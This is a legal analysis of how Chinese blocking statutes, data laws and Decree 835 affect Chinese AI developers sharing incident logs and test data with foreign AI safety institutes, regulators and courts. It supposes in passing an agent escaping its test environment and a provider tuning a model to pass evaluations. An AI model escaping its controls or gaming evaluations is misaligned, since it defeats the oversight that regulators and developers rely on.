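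Article 7 of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2014) also lets Chinese authorities send information without a request if it might help an investigation. Britain may use the information for any purpose, subject to any conditions China sets. If Chinese police discovered that someone was using a Chinese model against British targets, they could warn Britain this way, and the institute could probably see the warning too. The American agreement has no general provision of this kind.

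### Requests sent directly to the company

Foreign investigators can also bypass the treaties and write directly to the developer. Before 2024, a company that received such a letter knew it needed approval but not where to apply. Article 13 of the implementing provisions now gives it 30 days to report the request in writing, with copies of the legal documents, to the "office of the working mechanism" in the Ministry of Justice. The office consults the other authorities and can arrange for the foreign state to be told to make a formal request. According to CTILS, if the foreign state doesn't make one, or if China rejects it, the company may not hand over the evidence and has to deal with any consequences abroad itself.

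A developer that wants to volunteer evidence, perhaps to show that it wasn't responsible for an attack, must also apply to the same office under Article 14 of the provisions. The application must describe the case and the evidence, explain how the recipient will use and protect it, and address state secrets, data security and personal information. If the developer has an industry regulator, it must include that regulator's opinion. The office has 60 days to reply, or longer if the case is complicated.

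The article mentions companies protecting their own rights and interests, but Liao's translation adds "or other purposes", so a developer that only wanted to help catch a criminal could probably apply too.

According to CTILS, the CAC and the Ministry of Justice hold that a company with the office's approval doesn't need to follow the CAC's ordinary procedures for exporting data. The company is presumably also exempt from the Article 36 ban, though neither law makes this explicit.

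Liao points out that the provisions contain no criteria for approval and no way to challenge a refusal. Clark and colleagues warned in 2018 that asking the Chinese authorities for help could prompt them to investigate the company itself. A developer whose model has failed dangerously has reason to fear this, and may prefer to tell the foreign prosecutor that it can't help.

### When an AI matter becomes criminal

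CTILS recommends looking at who is asking and whether the request refers to a criminal investigation or particular charges. For example, a prosecutor might request a log to find out which account used a model to attack a hospital. This is part of a criminal investigation, so the Criminal Assistance Law applies. The law doesn't apply if an AI safety institute requests the same log to find out why the model's safeguards failed on a set of test prompts, because that is a technical query.

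A request from the institute serves a criminal case if the police asked the institute to get the log for them. Requests from a regulator that can fine companies but not prosecute them are usually outside this law, though the data laws may still apply. The Jingtian & Gongcheng lawyers concede that criminal, civil and administrative proceedings are not always easy to tell apart, because legal systems divide them differently.

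### When an institute's findings reach prosecutors

Suppose the institute asks for the log for its own research, the developer sends it, and the institute's staff notice signs of a crime. They pass the log to the police, who open a case. The developer has then given a foreign state evidence used in a criminal investigation. Whether the developer needed approval under the Criminal Assistance Law depends on how early an "investigation" begins.

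The official translation of Article 2 begins its list of criminal justice activities with "inspection, investigation", while China Justice Observer's *International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of China (2018)* (2018) has "investigation, criminal investigation". The Chinese words are *diaocha* (调查), which can mean almost any inquiry, and *zhencha* (侦查), the formal investigation of a crime by the police or another authorised body. Because the law lists *diaocha* separately, an official could argue that it covers inquiries made before a formal criminal investigation, including the institute's.

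A more likely explanation for the extra word is that the legislature needed a term for the National Supervisory Commission's corruption inquiries. Chinese law calls these *diaocha*, and they are not formally *zhencha* even when they lead to prosecution. The legislature created the commission in March 2018, seven months before it passed the Criminal Assistance Law. In any case, both words refer to activities in "criminal cases", and there was no such case when the institute asked for the log.

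The rules on official requests support this narrower reading. Where no treaty sets the contents of a request, Article 13 of the law requires the foreign state to describe the case, the people involved and the alleged facts. An institute studying a software failure couldn't complete such a request. It would be odd for the law to require official approval for the institute's research but give it no workable way to request that approval.

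A developer that sends a log for technical research, with no reason to expect a prosecution, probably doesn't break the Criminal Assistance Law if the institute later gives the log to the police. The ban applies to people in China, and the institute passes the log on from abroad. But once the developer learns that the police are involved, it needs approval to send any further logs or answers for their use.

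The developer's position is weaker if it knew from the start where the log was likely to go. CTILS describes companies that send evidence to foreign lawyers or affiliates, presenting this as an ordinary data transfer, when they really intend the evidence for a foreign prosecutor. In the Jingtian & Gongcheng lawyers' view, the transfer's true purpose is what counts, and such companies risk breaking Chinese law. An institute could be a similar intermediary. If the hospital attack is already in the news and the institute has said it will share its findings with the police, the developer can hardly call its disclosure purely technical.

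In many real incidents, a developer might suspect a crime without knowing whether anyone will investigate it, and an institute may be unable to promise that it will keep evidence of a serious crime from the police. The treaties' limits on later use cover only evidence that a state provides under the treaty, so a developer that sends a log directly to an institute can rely only on the institute's own undertakings. The developer would be wise to ask, before sending anything, when the institute would contact the police.

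## Whether an AI safety institute is a "law enforcement body"

Most requests from AI safety institutes don't involve a criminal case, so the remaining laws that may apply are the two data laws. Both ban disclosing data to a "foreign judicial or law enforcement body" (外国司法或者执法机构) without approval. None of the institutes is a court, so a developer has to work out whether the institute making the request is a "law enforcement body" (执法机构, *zhifa jigou*).

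Neither the Data Security Law nor the Personal Information Protection Law defines "foreign law enforcement body". Article 3 of the National People's Congress' Chinese text of the Data Security Law defines "data", "data handling" and "data security", but not this term, and the Personal Information Protection Law's list of definitions also omits it. Jones Day observed in 2021 that the Data Security Law didn't explain what would count as a transfer to such a body. Zhou and colleagues, writing the same summer, relied on the literal meaning of the words. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still paraphrased the ban without citing an official definition or a court ruling.

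If an official explanation exists, it is probably in one of the guides (释义) that the legislature's staff often write for new laws. These guides aren't binding, but officials consult them. Lawyers like to quote them too, although none of these lawyers quotes one.

### What "law enforcement" means in Chinese

The Chinese word for "law enforcement", *zhifa* (执法), literally means carrying out the law. It includes the everyday work of regulators, whereas the English term suggests police and prosecutors. State Council guidance from 2018 treats inspections and licensing as administrative enforcement (行政执法), alongside penalties and coercive measures. A food inspector's check of a restaurant kitchen is therefore *zhifa* even if the inspector finds nothing wrong.

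Chinese writers also use *zhifa* ("law enforcement") for foreign regulators. Hong's article, written while the data laws were still drafts, discusses administrative enforcement and criminal justice together. It applies *zhifa* to the European Commission's supervision of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, which was also a draft at the time.

The best official clue to the meaning of "law enforcement body" is in the data measures of MIIT, the industry ministry. Article 21 follows the structure of the Article 36 ban almost exactly, but the recipients are "foreign industrial, telecommunications or radio law enforcement bodies" (外国工业、电信、无线电执法机构). Feng's English rendering in *China's industry ministry gives itself more power over data transfers*, a news report on the draft, sounds just as strange. Since hardly any country has an industrial police force, the phrase makes sense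 only if it means regulators, such as Britain's Ofcom or the US Federal Communications Commission. The measures also use *zhifa* (执法, "law enforcement") for Chinese regulators, which carry out "enforcement investigations" (执法调查) under Article 29 when someone complains about a company's data security.

The term "law enforcement body" in the data laws can include regulators, even though the legislature named regulators explicitly in the Securities Law. Article 177 of that law, which has its own restriction on sending documents abroad, refers to overseas "securities regulatory bodies" (证券监督管理机构), but it covers a single industry, and the data laws needed a general term. Zhou and colleagues count the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a law enforcement body without hesitation. A data protection authority that can investigate and fine companies would count for the same reason.

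MIIT's measures rank below the two statutes and cover only one ministry's sector, so they are evidence of how officials use the term but don't define it for everyone. They also don't extend the term to AI safety institutes. Ofcom and the Federal Communications Commission can punish companies that break their rules. Testing models and publishing the results doesn't give a laboratory that power, even if a government funds it.

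### By institution

"Law enforcement body" has three plausible readings. On the simplest, an institution counts if it has enforcement powers of its own, such as the power to demand documents, inspect a company or fine it.

The text best supports a test based on what kind of body receives the data. Article 36 names a type of recipient and doesn't mention why the recipient wants the data. Legislators moved further in this direction when they dropped the condition that a foreign body had to have requested the data. Article 48, which sets the penalties, repeats the description of the recipient, so an official who wants to fine a developer has to show what kind of body received the data, but not why the body wanted it. This reading also helps companies, because they can look up a body's powers before they answer its letter.

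An AI safety institute may lack enforcement powers that its parent ministry has, and the statute doesn't specify which of the two to consider. An institute without these powers can also collect data for a body that has them. If officials considered only who sent the request, any foreign regulator could get around the ban by asking a laboratory to send it.

### By function

On a second reading, the ban's application depends on whether the particular request is part of enforcement. Yin and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, describe the ban this way, as covering data that goes to foreign governments or courts "in connection with law enforcement or judicial proceedings".

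The argument for this reading rests on the law's purpose. Hong reports that the legislature added the ban to the Criminal Assistance Law because foreign authorities had been asking people in China for help without permission, and it wanted to resist "long-arm jurisdiction". Hong sees the matching article in the draft Data Security Law as continuing the same policy. An institute that can't punish a refusal isn't exercising jurisdiction, and it isn't bypassing a legal assistance treaty, since those treaties have no procedure for research into why a model's safeguards failed.

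The text of Article 36 gives the function reading less support, because it doesn't mention proceedings. Legislatures that want such a limit can write one. For example, Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Hong's article discusses, deals with foreign court judgments and administrative decisions that *require* a company to hand over personal data. Article 36 has no equivalent condition, so a developer that used the function reading to justify sending data to a regulator, on the ground that the regulator only wanted it for research, would have no express wording to rely on.

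The function reading is more persuasive when it widens the ban. If a regulator asks an institute to get a log for an investigation, a Chinese official would have good reason to treat the institute as part of the regulator for that purpose. A cautious developer should therefore seek approval if either the institute has enforcement powers or the request serves another body's enforcement.

### By government

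On the widest reading, "law enforcement body" covers every foreign executive agency. Zhou and colleagues write that, taken literally, the term could include "any executive branch of the US government". They may have meant only agencies that enforce laws, since their examples are the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which both do.

Still, a serious argument for this view is that Chinese officials can't see where a document goes once it enters a foreign government. Article 1 of the Data Security Law lists sovereignty and national security among the law's aims, and an official who cares most about those aims has little reason to trust another state's limits on sharing documents between its agencies.

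But the legislature could have used broader wording, as it did in the Criminal Assistance Law of 2018, which bans giving evidence "to a foreign state" (向外国). Three years later, it wrote "judicial or law enforcement body" in both data laws. Article 7 of the Data Security Law also contains a promise to protect the lawful and orderly free flow of data, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a permit for every contact with a foreign civil servant.

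Treating every executive agency as a "law enforcement body" would also have strange consequences. Chinese companies send thousands of applications a year to the US Patent and Trademark Office, which is an executive agency. Under that reading, each application drawn from files in China would need approval under Article 36, and an engineer who emailed a drawing without approval could be fined personally. No law firm seems to advise its clients that they need this approval.

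### Britain's AI Security Institute

Because the British institute can't compel developers to cooperate, it is not a law enforcement body on the institution reading.

However, the institute has no legal existence apart from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a log sent to the institute is legally a log sent to the department. The department's minister has enforcement powers under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. The minister can restrict telecoms companies' use of equipment from suppliers that the government considers a security risk, and fine companies that disobey. The government used the act against Huawei. A Chinese official almost certainly knows this, and might decide that the whole department is a "telecommunications law enforcement body" of the kind MIIT had in mind.

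The more natural test is whether the unit that asks for the data, or anyone on whose behalf it asks, can use legal powers against the developer. Enforcement powers elsewhere in the same ministry should not be enough. Nearly every ministry has someone who can impose fines, so counting those powers would turn the institution reading into the government reading, with all of its problems. In Britain, Ofcom does most of the telecoms enforcement, and the institute's staff have no part in it.

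The Article 36 ban probably doesn't cover an ordinary research request from the British institute. Article 41 uses the same words, so it probably doesn't cover such a request for personal information either. That would change as soon as Parliament gave the institute power to compel developers, because the institute would then be a law enforcement body, and the ban covers even voluntary disclosures to those. A developer that had cooperated for years might then need approval to send the same kind of email.

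### The American centre

NIST, which houses the US centre, doesn't regulate AI companies. Its one compulsory power is to issue subpoenas when it investigates building collapses, and only a very literal reading of "law enforcement body" would include the centre for that reason.

Face recognition testing is close to a precedent. NIST has long run a testing programme for face recognition software, and Chinese companies including SenseTime and CloudWalk have submitted algorithms to it, some of them after Article 36 took effect. An algorithm is data under Article 3, as a model's weights are. No Chinese authority appears to have objected in public. The companies may have sent the software from outside China or asked permission privately, and a program that matches faces is less sensitive than the log of an agent that escaped from its test environment. Still, the submissions are some evidence that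 Chinese officials do not regard NIST as a law enforcement body.

The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, is a bigger worry because it also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls and employs its own criminal investigators. When the department reorganised the AI centre in June 2025, it said the centre would regularly coordinate with other parts of the department, including the bureau.

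A technical record could easily interest both. Server logs often show which chips a model runs on. Suppose the centre asks a Chinese developer for the logs of an agent's failure, and they reveal Nvidia processors that US rules bar from sale to China. The bureau would want to know who supplied the processors, even though the centre requested the logs to learn why the agent misbehaved. If the centre's request asked about hardware, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that it served export enforcement, and the developer would need approval under the function reading.

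The centre also studies the AI of "adversary" countries, and examining a rival's models for backdoors is closer to intelligence than to law enforcement. China has separate laws on state secrets and espionage for that, so an official who distrusts the centre could stop a disclosure without using Article 36.

The ban probably does not cover answering a narrow question about a model's behaviour if the hardware details are removed. This is less certain than for Britain, and it depends much more on what the centre asks for.

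### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is a law enforcement body on any of the three readings. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the powers it has had under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation and other information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to make changes, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can back these powers with fines under Article 101 of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

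The Commission, rather than the AI Office, formally imposes the fines. This doesn't help a Chinese developer, because the office is part of the Commission and prepares its cases.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows European Commission officials evaluating a model to request its weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can also request every level of access that the provider's employees have, and ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission must specify what it wants and by when, and the access has to suit the aims of the evaluation. If the model runs on servers in Hangzhou, almost everything the officials can request is data stored in China.

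The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the Commission's evaluators look at. This protects the evaluation, since a provider that could watch the tests might tune its model to pass them. But a Chinese provider could not then tell its own government exactly which data it had handed over.

A developer would have only a weak argument that an evaluation isn't enforcement until the Commission opens a formal case. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its powers before it opens proceedings, and Yin and colleagues' summary of the Chinese ban mentions "proceedings". But one purpose of an evaluation is to check whether a provider is obeying the AI Act, and an inspection of that kind counts as *zhifa* (law enforcement) in Chinese usage. Even before opening a case, the Commission can order emergency measures that keep a model off the market if there is an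 urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts, such as a university laboratory or a private testing company, to evaluate a model. These experts have no enforcement powers of their own, but they would be acting for the Commission, so the developer should treat giving them access as giving the Commission access.

Informal contact is harder to classify. The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" about a provider's internal testing and safeguards before it asks for access. Under the institution reading, written answers drawn from records in China need approval even if the conversation is friendly. The function reading leads to the same result because the dialogue can end in a formal demand. But if a Chinese researcher emails unpublished test results to an AI Office scientist after a conference, the institution reading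 covers the email and the function reading probably doesn't. The text favours the institution reading, so the researcher would be taking a real legal risk, even if officials in Beijing would be unlikely to pursue the case.

The ban can also affect a developer before anyone requests data. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider outside the EU has to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for the AI Office for ten years. Providers of open-weight models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk" as defined in the act, which the most capable ones may. The developer sends this file from China because a regulator may ask for it. If Zhou and colleagues are right about transfers made with a foreign agency in mind, the representative couldn't give the file to the AI Office without Chinese approval.

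China's justice ministry has already blocked one Commission demand, in the Nuctech case that Mei describes. But it acted under Decree 835, which doesn't require the foreign authority to be a law enforcement body, so its notice blocking the demand doesn't help interpret Article 36.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission began to use its new powers within weeks. In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported, based on Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen's interview with the news site Euractiv, that the Commission had sent information requests to selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, how they monitor use after release, what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.

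The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen said only that it had left out some providers because it had talked with them closely in recent months. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had replied by publication. Euractiv was guessing at the recipients, so its list isn't evidence that the Commission passed over Chinese companies.

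Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 AI companies. With that many recipients, at least one may well be a Chinese developer, but no public report confirms this. A copyright request is also a formal demand from a regulator, so Article 36 would apply to the answer just as it would to an answer about security. The developer could more easily provide a summary of training data it has already published than a list of sources from its internal files.

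Chinese developers will probably receive such requests eventually. Christoph notes that the Commission plans to send more requests, and more detailed ones, to companies that haven't signed its voluntary code of practice. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories. TikTok and AliExpress were also early targets of the Commission under the Digital Services Act. The main constraint is the small size of the unit that oversees the most powerful models. Christoph cites a report that recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

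### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that the economy ministry oversees. It can't compel or punish a developer. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on guidance and sets no fines, so the institute has little AI enforcement to assist. An ordinary request from it very probably falls outside both Chinese bans.

South Korea's institute is harder to classify. It belongs to a government-funded research organisation, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and cannot impose fines. But the country's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, lets the science ministry investigate companies and impose modest fines. Developers of the largest models must also report to the ministry on how they manage risks. If the ministry asked the institute to help check one of those reports, it would be taking part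 in enforcement. A Chinese developer should therefore ask the institute whether its questions come from the ministry.

In Singapore, a centre at Nanyang Technological University acts as the national institute. Of all the institutes, it least resembles a law enforcement body. But its funder, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, regulates telecoms and can penalise companies. A letter from the authority would be more likely to count as a request from a law enforcement body than a letter from the university, even if both asked for the same test results.

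### Offices that receive incident reports

Some governments now require developers to report dangerous failures, and the office that receives the reports isn't always the one that enforces the requirement. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, a developer of one of the largest models normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office can't fine anyone for missing the deadline. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty for a large developer can reach $1 million.

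Zhou and colleagues count American state courts along with federal ones, so it makes no difference that California isn't a country. The institution reading would probably exclude the emergency office, which plans for earthquakes and wildfires. Its law enforcement branch coordinates police help in disasters and has no role in supervising AI companies.

The function reading suggests that the office is a law enforcement body. The developer files the report because the law requires it, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. The act also allows the office to pass reports to other state bodies and to the federal government. California has divided one system between two offices, and a Chinese official might not accept that this division decides whether Chinese law applies. Either reading could prevail, but a developer that has to file such a report should assume that it needs approval if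 the report draws on records in China.

Other reporting duties are easier to classify. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is plainly a law enforcement body. Under amendments that the governor and legislature agreed to in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act puts its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. That department regularly fines banks and insurers, so the ban would very likely cover an incident report to New York.

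### When an institute passes data on

An institute that isn't a law enforcement body can still pass the data it receives to one. As Article 36 is worded, the developer isn't responsible for that second transfer, because the institute makes it, and does so from outside China. But an official could still ask what the developer controlled, what it knew and whether it consented, which are the questions Zhou and colleagues raise about foreign affiliates.

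A developer that sends test results to an AI safety institute for research, and learns a year later that a regulator has a copy, has a good defence under all of the blocking rules. The defence is weaker if the institute had published a policy of sharing results with regulators. If the developer knew that a regulator had asked the institute to collect the data, the developer has in substance given the data to the regulator.

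Data is most likely to reach enforcement officials within a single government. Britain's institute works for the same minister as the officials who restrict telecoms equipment, and the US AI centre works for the same secretary as the export investigators. Data can also pass between governments. Christoph lists the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea among the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If the British institute sent a Chinese developer's log to its EU colleagues, the log would reach an office that can have the developer fined. The network works on evaluation methods and documentation standards, and there is no sign that members routinely exchange companies' confidential files. A developer would still be wise to rule out such exchanges in writing.

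A written promise from the institute is good evidence of what the developer knew and intended, and it supports the argument that the request has nothing to do with enforcement. Even if an official rejects that argument, the promise might save the developer from a fine, because China's Administrative Penalty Law generally spares a party that can prove it was not at fault. A developer that checked the institute's powers, got a promise and wrote down its reasoning would have some evidence for that defence.

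An institute cannot contract out of its own country's laws, so a court order or a statutory duty to disclose would override its promise to limit how it uses the data. If the institute is a directorate within a department, its promise may not stop the rest of the department from using the data unless the department signs too. Chinese officials also have no obligation to believe the promise.

Institutes may offer not to share data "without the developer's consent", but this wording creates a risk for the developer. If the developer later consents to a transfer to a regulator, it has agreed to the disclosure, and consent is one of the things Zhou and colleagues would look for. It would be safer to require Chinese approval as well before any transfer to a regulator, prosecutor or export control agency. The institute should also promise to warn the developer before obeying a legal order to hand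 over the data, if the law allows it.

Chinese rules require a written agreement for some data anyway. Under Article 18 of MIIT's measures, a company that provides "important data" to anyone must sign a data security agreement with the recipient and check that the recipient can protect the data. Article 10 lists artificial intelligence among the fields in which a threat to national security can make data important. A detailed account of how an advanced model broke out of its controls might therefore count as important data. If so, the developer would also need a security assessment before sending the account abroad, whatever the institute's status.

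A promise of confidentiality does not help if the first recipient is itself a law enforcement body. The Commission's implementing regulation already restricts the disclosure of business secrets that the Commission obtains for its proceedings, and the experts it appoints must keep what they see confidential. These duties may reassure a developer about its competitors, but they do not change how Article 36 applies, because the developer has provided the data to a law enforcement body as soon as the Commission receives it.

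### Likely answers

These are predictions of how Chinese officials would classify each body if a developer sent it data stored in mainland China. They apply equally to Articles 36 and 41.

| Recipient | Powers over AI developers | Law enforcement body? | Confidence | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | None | Probably not | Fairly high | New legal powers, or a request made for a regulator |
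| US centre at NIST | None | Probably not | Moderate | Questions about chips or suppliers that would help export investigators |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine | Yes | High | An official Chinese interpretation limited to formal proceedings, for informal contacts only |
| Expert appointed by the Commission | Acts on the Commission's behalf | Treat as yes | Fairly high | Separate research with no link to the Commission |
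| Japan's institute | None | Probably not | Fairly high | A request made for a ministry with enforcement powers |
| South Korea's institute | None, but the science ministry can investigate and fine | Probably not, for research | Moderate | Work for the ministry on a company's compliance |
| Singapore's institute | None | No | High | A request from the telecoms regulator that funds it |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives compulsory reports; the Attorney General can sue | Unclear; safer to assume yes | Low | Chinese guidance on compulsory reports |
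| New York's AI office | Part of a financial regulator that can fine | Very likely | Fairly high | A move to a body without enforcement powers |

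## When a foreign authority insists on the data

A developer without approval can tell a foreign authority that Chinese law forbids it to answer. An AI safety institute with no legal powers has to accept this. Courts and regulators usually don't accept it, and the developer must then decide which country's law to break. No published case concerns AI safety records, so the best guides are cases about office computers, bank records and email.

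### American courts

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A judge can fine a party that refuses. The leading case on discovery that foreign law forbids is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987). A light aircraft made by two French state-owned companies had crashed in Iowa. When the injured people sued and asked for documents, the companies cited France's 1968 blocking statute. The Supreme Court held that American courts could still order the companies to produce evidence, even if obeying broke French law.

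Comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws, requires a judge to weigh the two countries' interests first. The US Supreme Court listed five considerations: how important the documents are to the case, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether it is available another way, and which country's important interests would suffer more. Many courts also consider how much hardship compliance would cause the company and whether the company has acted in good faith.

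Suppose a family sues a Chinese chatbot company in California over a user's death and wants an incident record from Hangzhou. The record is central to the case and easy to specify, which favours the family, although its Chinese origin favours the company. The company would struggle to prove hardship, however, given the lack of published penalties under Article 36 or Article 41.

Chinese companies have often lost when they argued in US courts that Chinese law barred them from handing over information. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a fine of $10,000 a day against a Beijing company that had cited China's state secrets rules. In a 2019 dispute over three Chinese banks' records, another appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day for each bank.

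Two later decisions found that the Personal Information Protection Law didn't forbid the disclosure at all. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), an American maker of chip-design software accused a Swedish engineering group of using unlicensed copies and wanted to inspect computers at the group's Beijing subsidiary. A federal court in California ordered the subsidiary to send the computers to the United States. The subsidiary objected that the law required separate consent from each employee whose information was on them. In *Owen v. Elastos Foundation* (2023), a lawsuit over a cryptocurrency, a New York court adopted the California court's reading of the law and ordered the defendants to hand over documents.

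Both courts relied on Article 13(3), which allows a company to process personal information without consent when the processing is necessary to fulfil statutory duties or obligations. The courts treated an American discovery order as such an obligation because Article 13(3) doesn't expressly require the obligation to come from Chinese law.

Scholars have replied that Article 41 has no such exception. Article 13 determines whether a company needs the person's consent, while Article 41 requires the Chinese state's approval. If a foreign court order were enough to satisfy the law, Article 41 would have no effect in the situation it was written for. Article 13 also can't affect the Article 36 ban, which is in a different statute.

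The scholars are right about the Chinese text, but this may not help a developer much. A judge who accepts that Article 41 forbids the disclosure still has to weigh the interests under *Aérospatiale*, and may well order the disclosure anyway. A developer is better protected if it has no office, assets or paying customers in the United States, because it can then ignore a discovery order with few consequences.

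### The Nuctech mailboxes

The European Commission's dispute with Nuctech began two years before China blocked the Commission's request. The Commission was acting under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets it investigate whether money from a non-EU government has given a company an unfair advantage in Europe. It ordered inspections on 16 April 2024, and its officials visited Nuctech's premises in Poland and the Netherlands later that month.

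The officials wanted to read the mailboxes of certain employees and managers. Nuctech refused because the mailboxes were on its parent company's servers in China and it believed that opening them would break Chinese law. The Commission told Nuctech to preserve the mailboxes and repeated its request for them after the inspections, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission's Extensive Dawn Raid Powers* (2024).

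Nuctech's Polish and Dutch companies sued on 29 May 2024, in a case that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 29 May 2024* (2024) lists as T-284/24. They asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend the requests for the mailboxes until it had ruled. A&O Shearman's *EU foreign subsidy regulation general court refuses to suspend* reports that the companies cited several Chinese provisions, including the Article 36 and Article 41 bans, the Data Security Law's rule on exporting important data (Article 31) and a provision of the state secrets law (Article 28).

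The court's president refused the suspension on 12 August 2024, in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). Nuctech had to show that it had an arguable case and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment. The president also weighed Nuctech's interests against the public's. Nuctech failed at every stage, as Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies* explains.

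In considering whether Nuctech had an arguable case, the president rejected its claim that the Commission had gone beyond its territory. EU law can apply to conduct anywhere if that conduct has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. If the Commission couldn't reach data abroad, companies would move files to foreign servers to avoid investigation. Nuctech's argument about Chinese law was too brief for the president to assess.

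The argument about harm failed for lack of evidence. Nuctech could seek compensation later for any Chinese fines, since these would be a financial loss. Criminal penalties were a risk only if the emails contained state secrets, and Nuctech hadn't shown that they did. It also hadn't shown that it had taken the steps needed to get authorisation from the Chinese authorities.

When weighing the interests, the president noted that Nuctech had chosen to enter the European market and so had accepted its rules. If the company could avoid an inspection by storing data in China, it would have a "competitive and procedural advantage" over European-owned companies.

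Nuctech appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in March 2025. It considered only whether the matter was urgent. It accepted that losing a business licence would be worse than a fine, but found that Nuctech had given too little information to show the harm would be irreparable. Neither court decided whether Article 36 covers the mailboxes, or whether a real conflict with Chinese law could excuse a refusal.

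A Chinese AI developer could avoid Nuctech's mistakes by applying for Chinese approval before it refuses a request, keeping the reply, and giving the court a detailed expert opinion on Chinese law. That might win it a suspension, though the point about storing data abroad would still count against it.

Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the Commission can fine a company that refuses to provide data up to 1% of its annual turnover, and add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It can also decide the case on the facts it already has, which may produce a worse result for the company. In December 2025 the Commission moved the Nuctech investigation to its in-depth phase.

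The General Court held a hearing on the main case on 14 April 2026. Crofts (2026) reports in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* that Nuctech's lawyers accused the EU of meddling in how companies organise their IT systems. The Commission's lawyers answered that businesses active in Europe had to follow its rules and not hinder their enforcement. The judges also explored whether Nuctech could challenge the Commission's later decisions ordering it to hand over 21 mailboxes. The court doesn't appear to have given judgment as of early December 2026.

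### Decree 835

The day before the hearing, China published Decree 835, which gave its Ministry of Justice a way to intervene in such disputes. Premier Li Qiang had signed it on 7 April 2026. The decree took effect "upon publication", according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), so commentaries date its entry into force to either 7 or 13 April.

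Article 6 of the *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Xinhua, 2026, in Chinese and English) sets out the procedure. The Ministry of Justice works with other departments to identify improper measures, and it can investigate and hold talks with the foreign state. Any organisation or individual concerned can suggest that it examine a measure, so a developer that receives an unwelcome demand could ask the ministry to examine it.

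The ministry must consider whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations, and whether the conduct in question has an appropriate connection with the foreign state. It must also consider whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations, along with any other relevant factor. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* says the standard is deliberately broad and that it is hard to predict which foreign requests will meet it.

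The connection test is the most useful one for a foreign regulator, because China doesn't treat all extraterritorial jurisdiction as improper. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) points out that the decree expressly affirms China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction for the first time. Article 4 allows it over conduct with an "appropriate" connection to China. If both countries claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, they may settle the matter by treaty, through diplomats or in talks between the responsible authorities. A European regulator could argue that a chatbot with millions of European users has at least an "appropriate" connection to Europe.

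Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, the prohibition on carrying it out or assisting it is wider than the Article 36 ban, because it isn't limited to people in China or data stored there. A developer's Paris office, its French lawyers and its cloud provider could all count as "assisting". So could a Singapore subsidiary that hands over a copy it has held for months, even though the Article 36 ban probably wouldn't cover that handover.

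The text is not entirely clear on whether the prohibition requires an announcement. The ministry "may" publish its finding, and the prohibition is in a separate sentence that doesn't mention publication. But a company can hardly be expected to know about an unpublished finding, and CMS describes the prohibition as following from the announcement.

### What the ministry can do to those who disobey

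An announcement carries no fine of its own. Under the decree, the authorities can inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of carrying out or assisting an improper measure, and copy documents (Article 12). They can also summon the company for a talk and order it to correct its conduct. The Ministry of Justice can issue a prohibition order that forbids a particular company or person from carrying out the measure (Article 13).

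Article 17 allows the authorities to exclude an organization that breaks a prohibition order from government procurement, restrict its trade and its staff's travel, and fine it. They can also stop it from sending data out of China or receiving data from China. For an AI company with engineers in both Hangzhou and Singapore, being unable to send data from Hangzhou to Singapore could be worse than any fine.

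Under Article 8, the authorities can add a foreign organisation or individual to a Malicious Entity List for promoting or taking part in an improper measure. They can then deny the listed party visas, freeze its assets in China, fine it, and forbid people in China to give it data. These measures can extend to organisations that the listed party controls or helped to set up or run.

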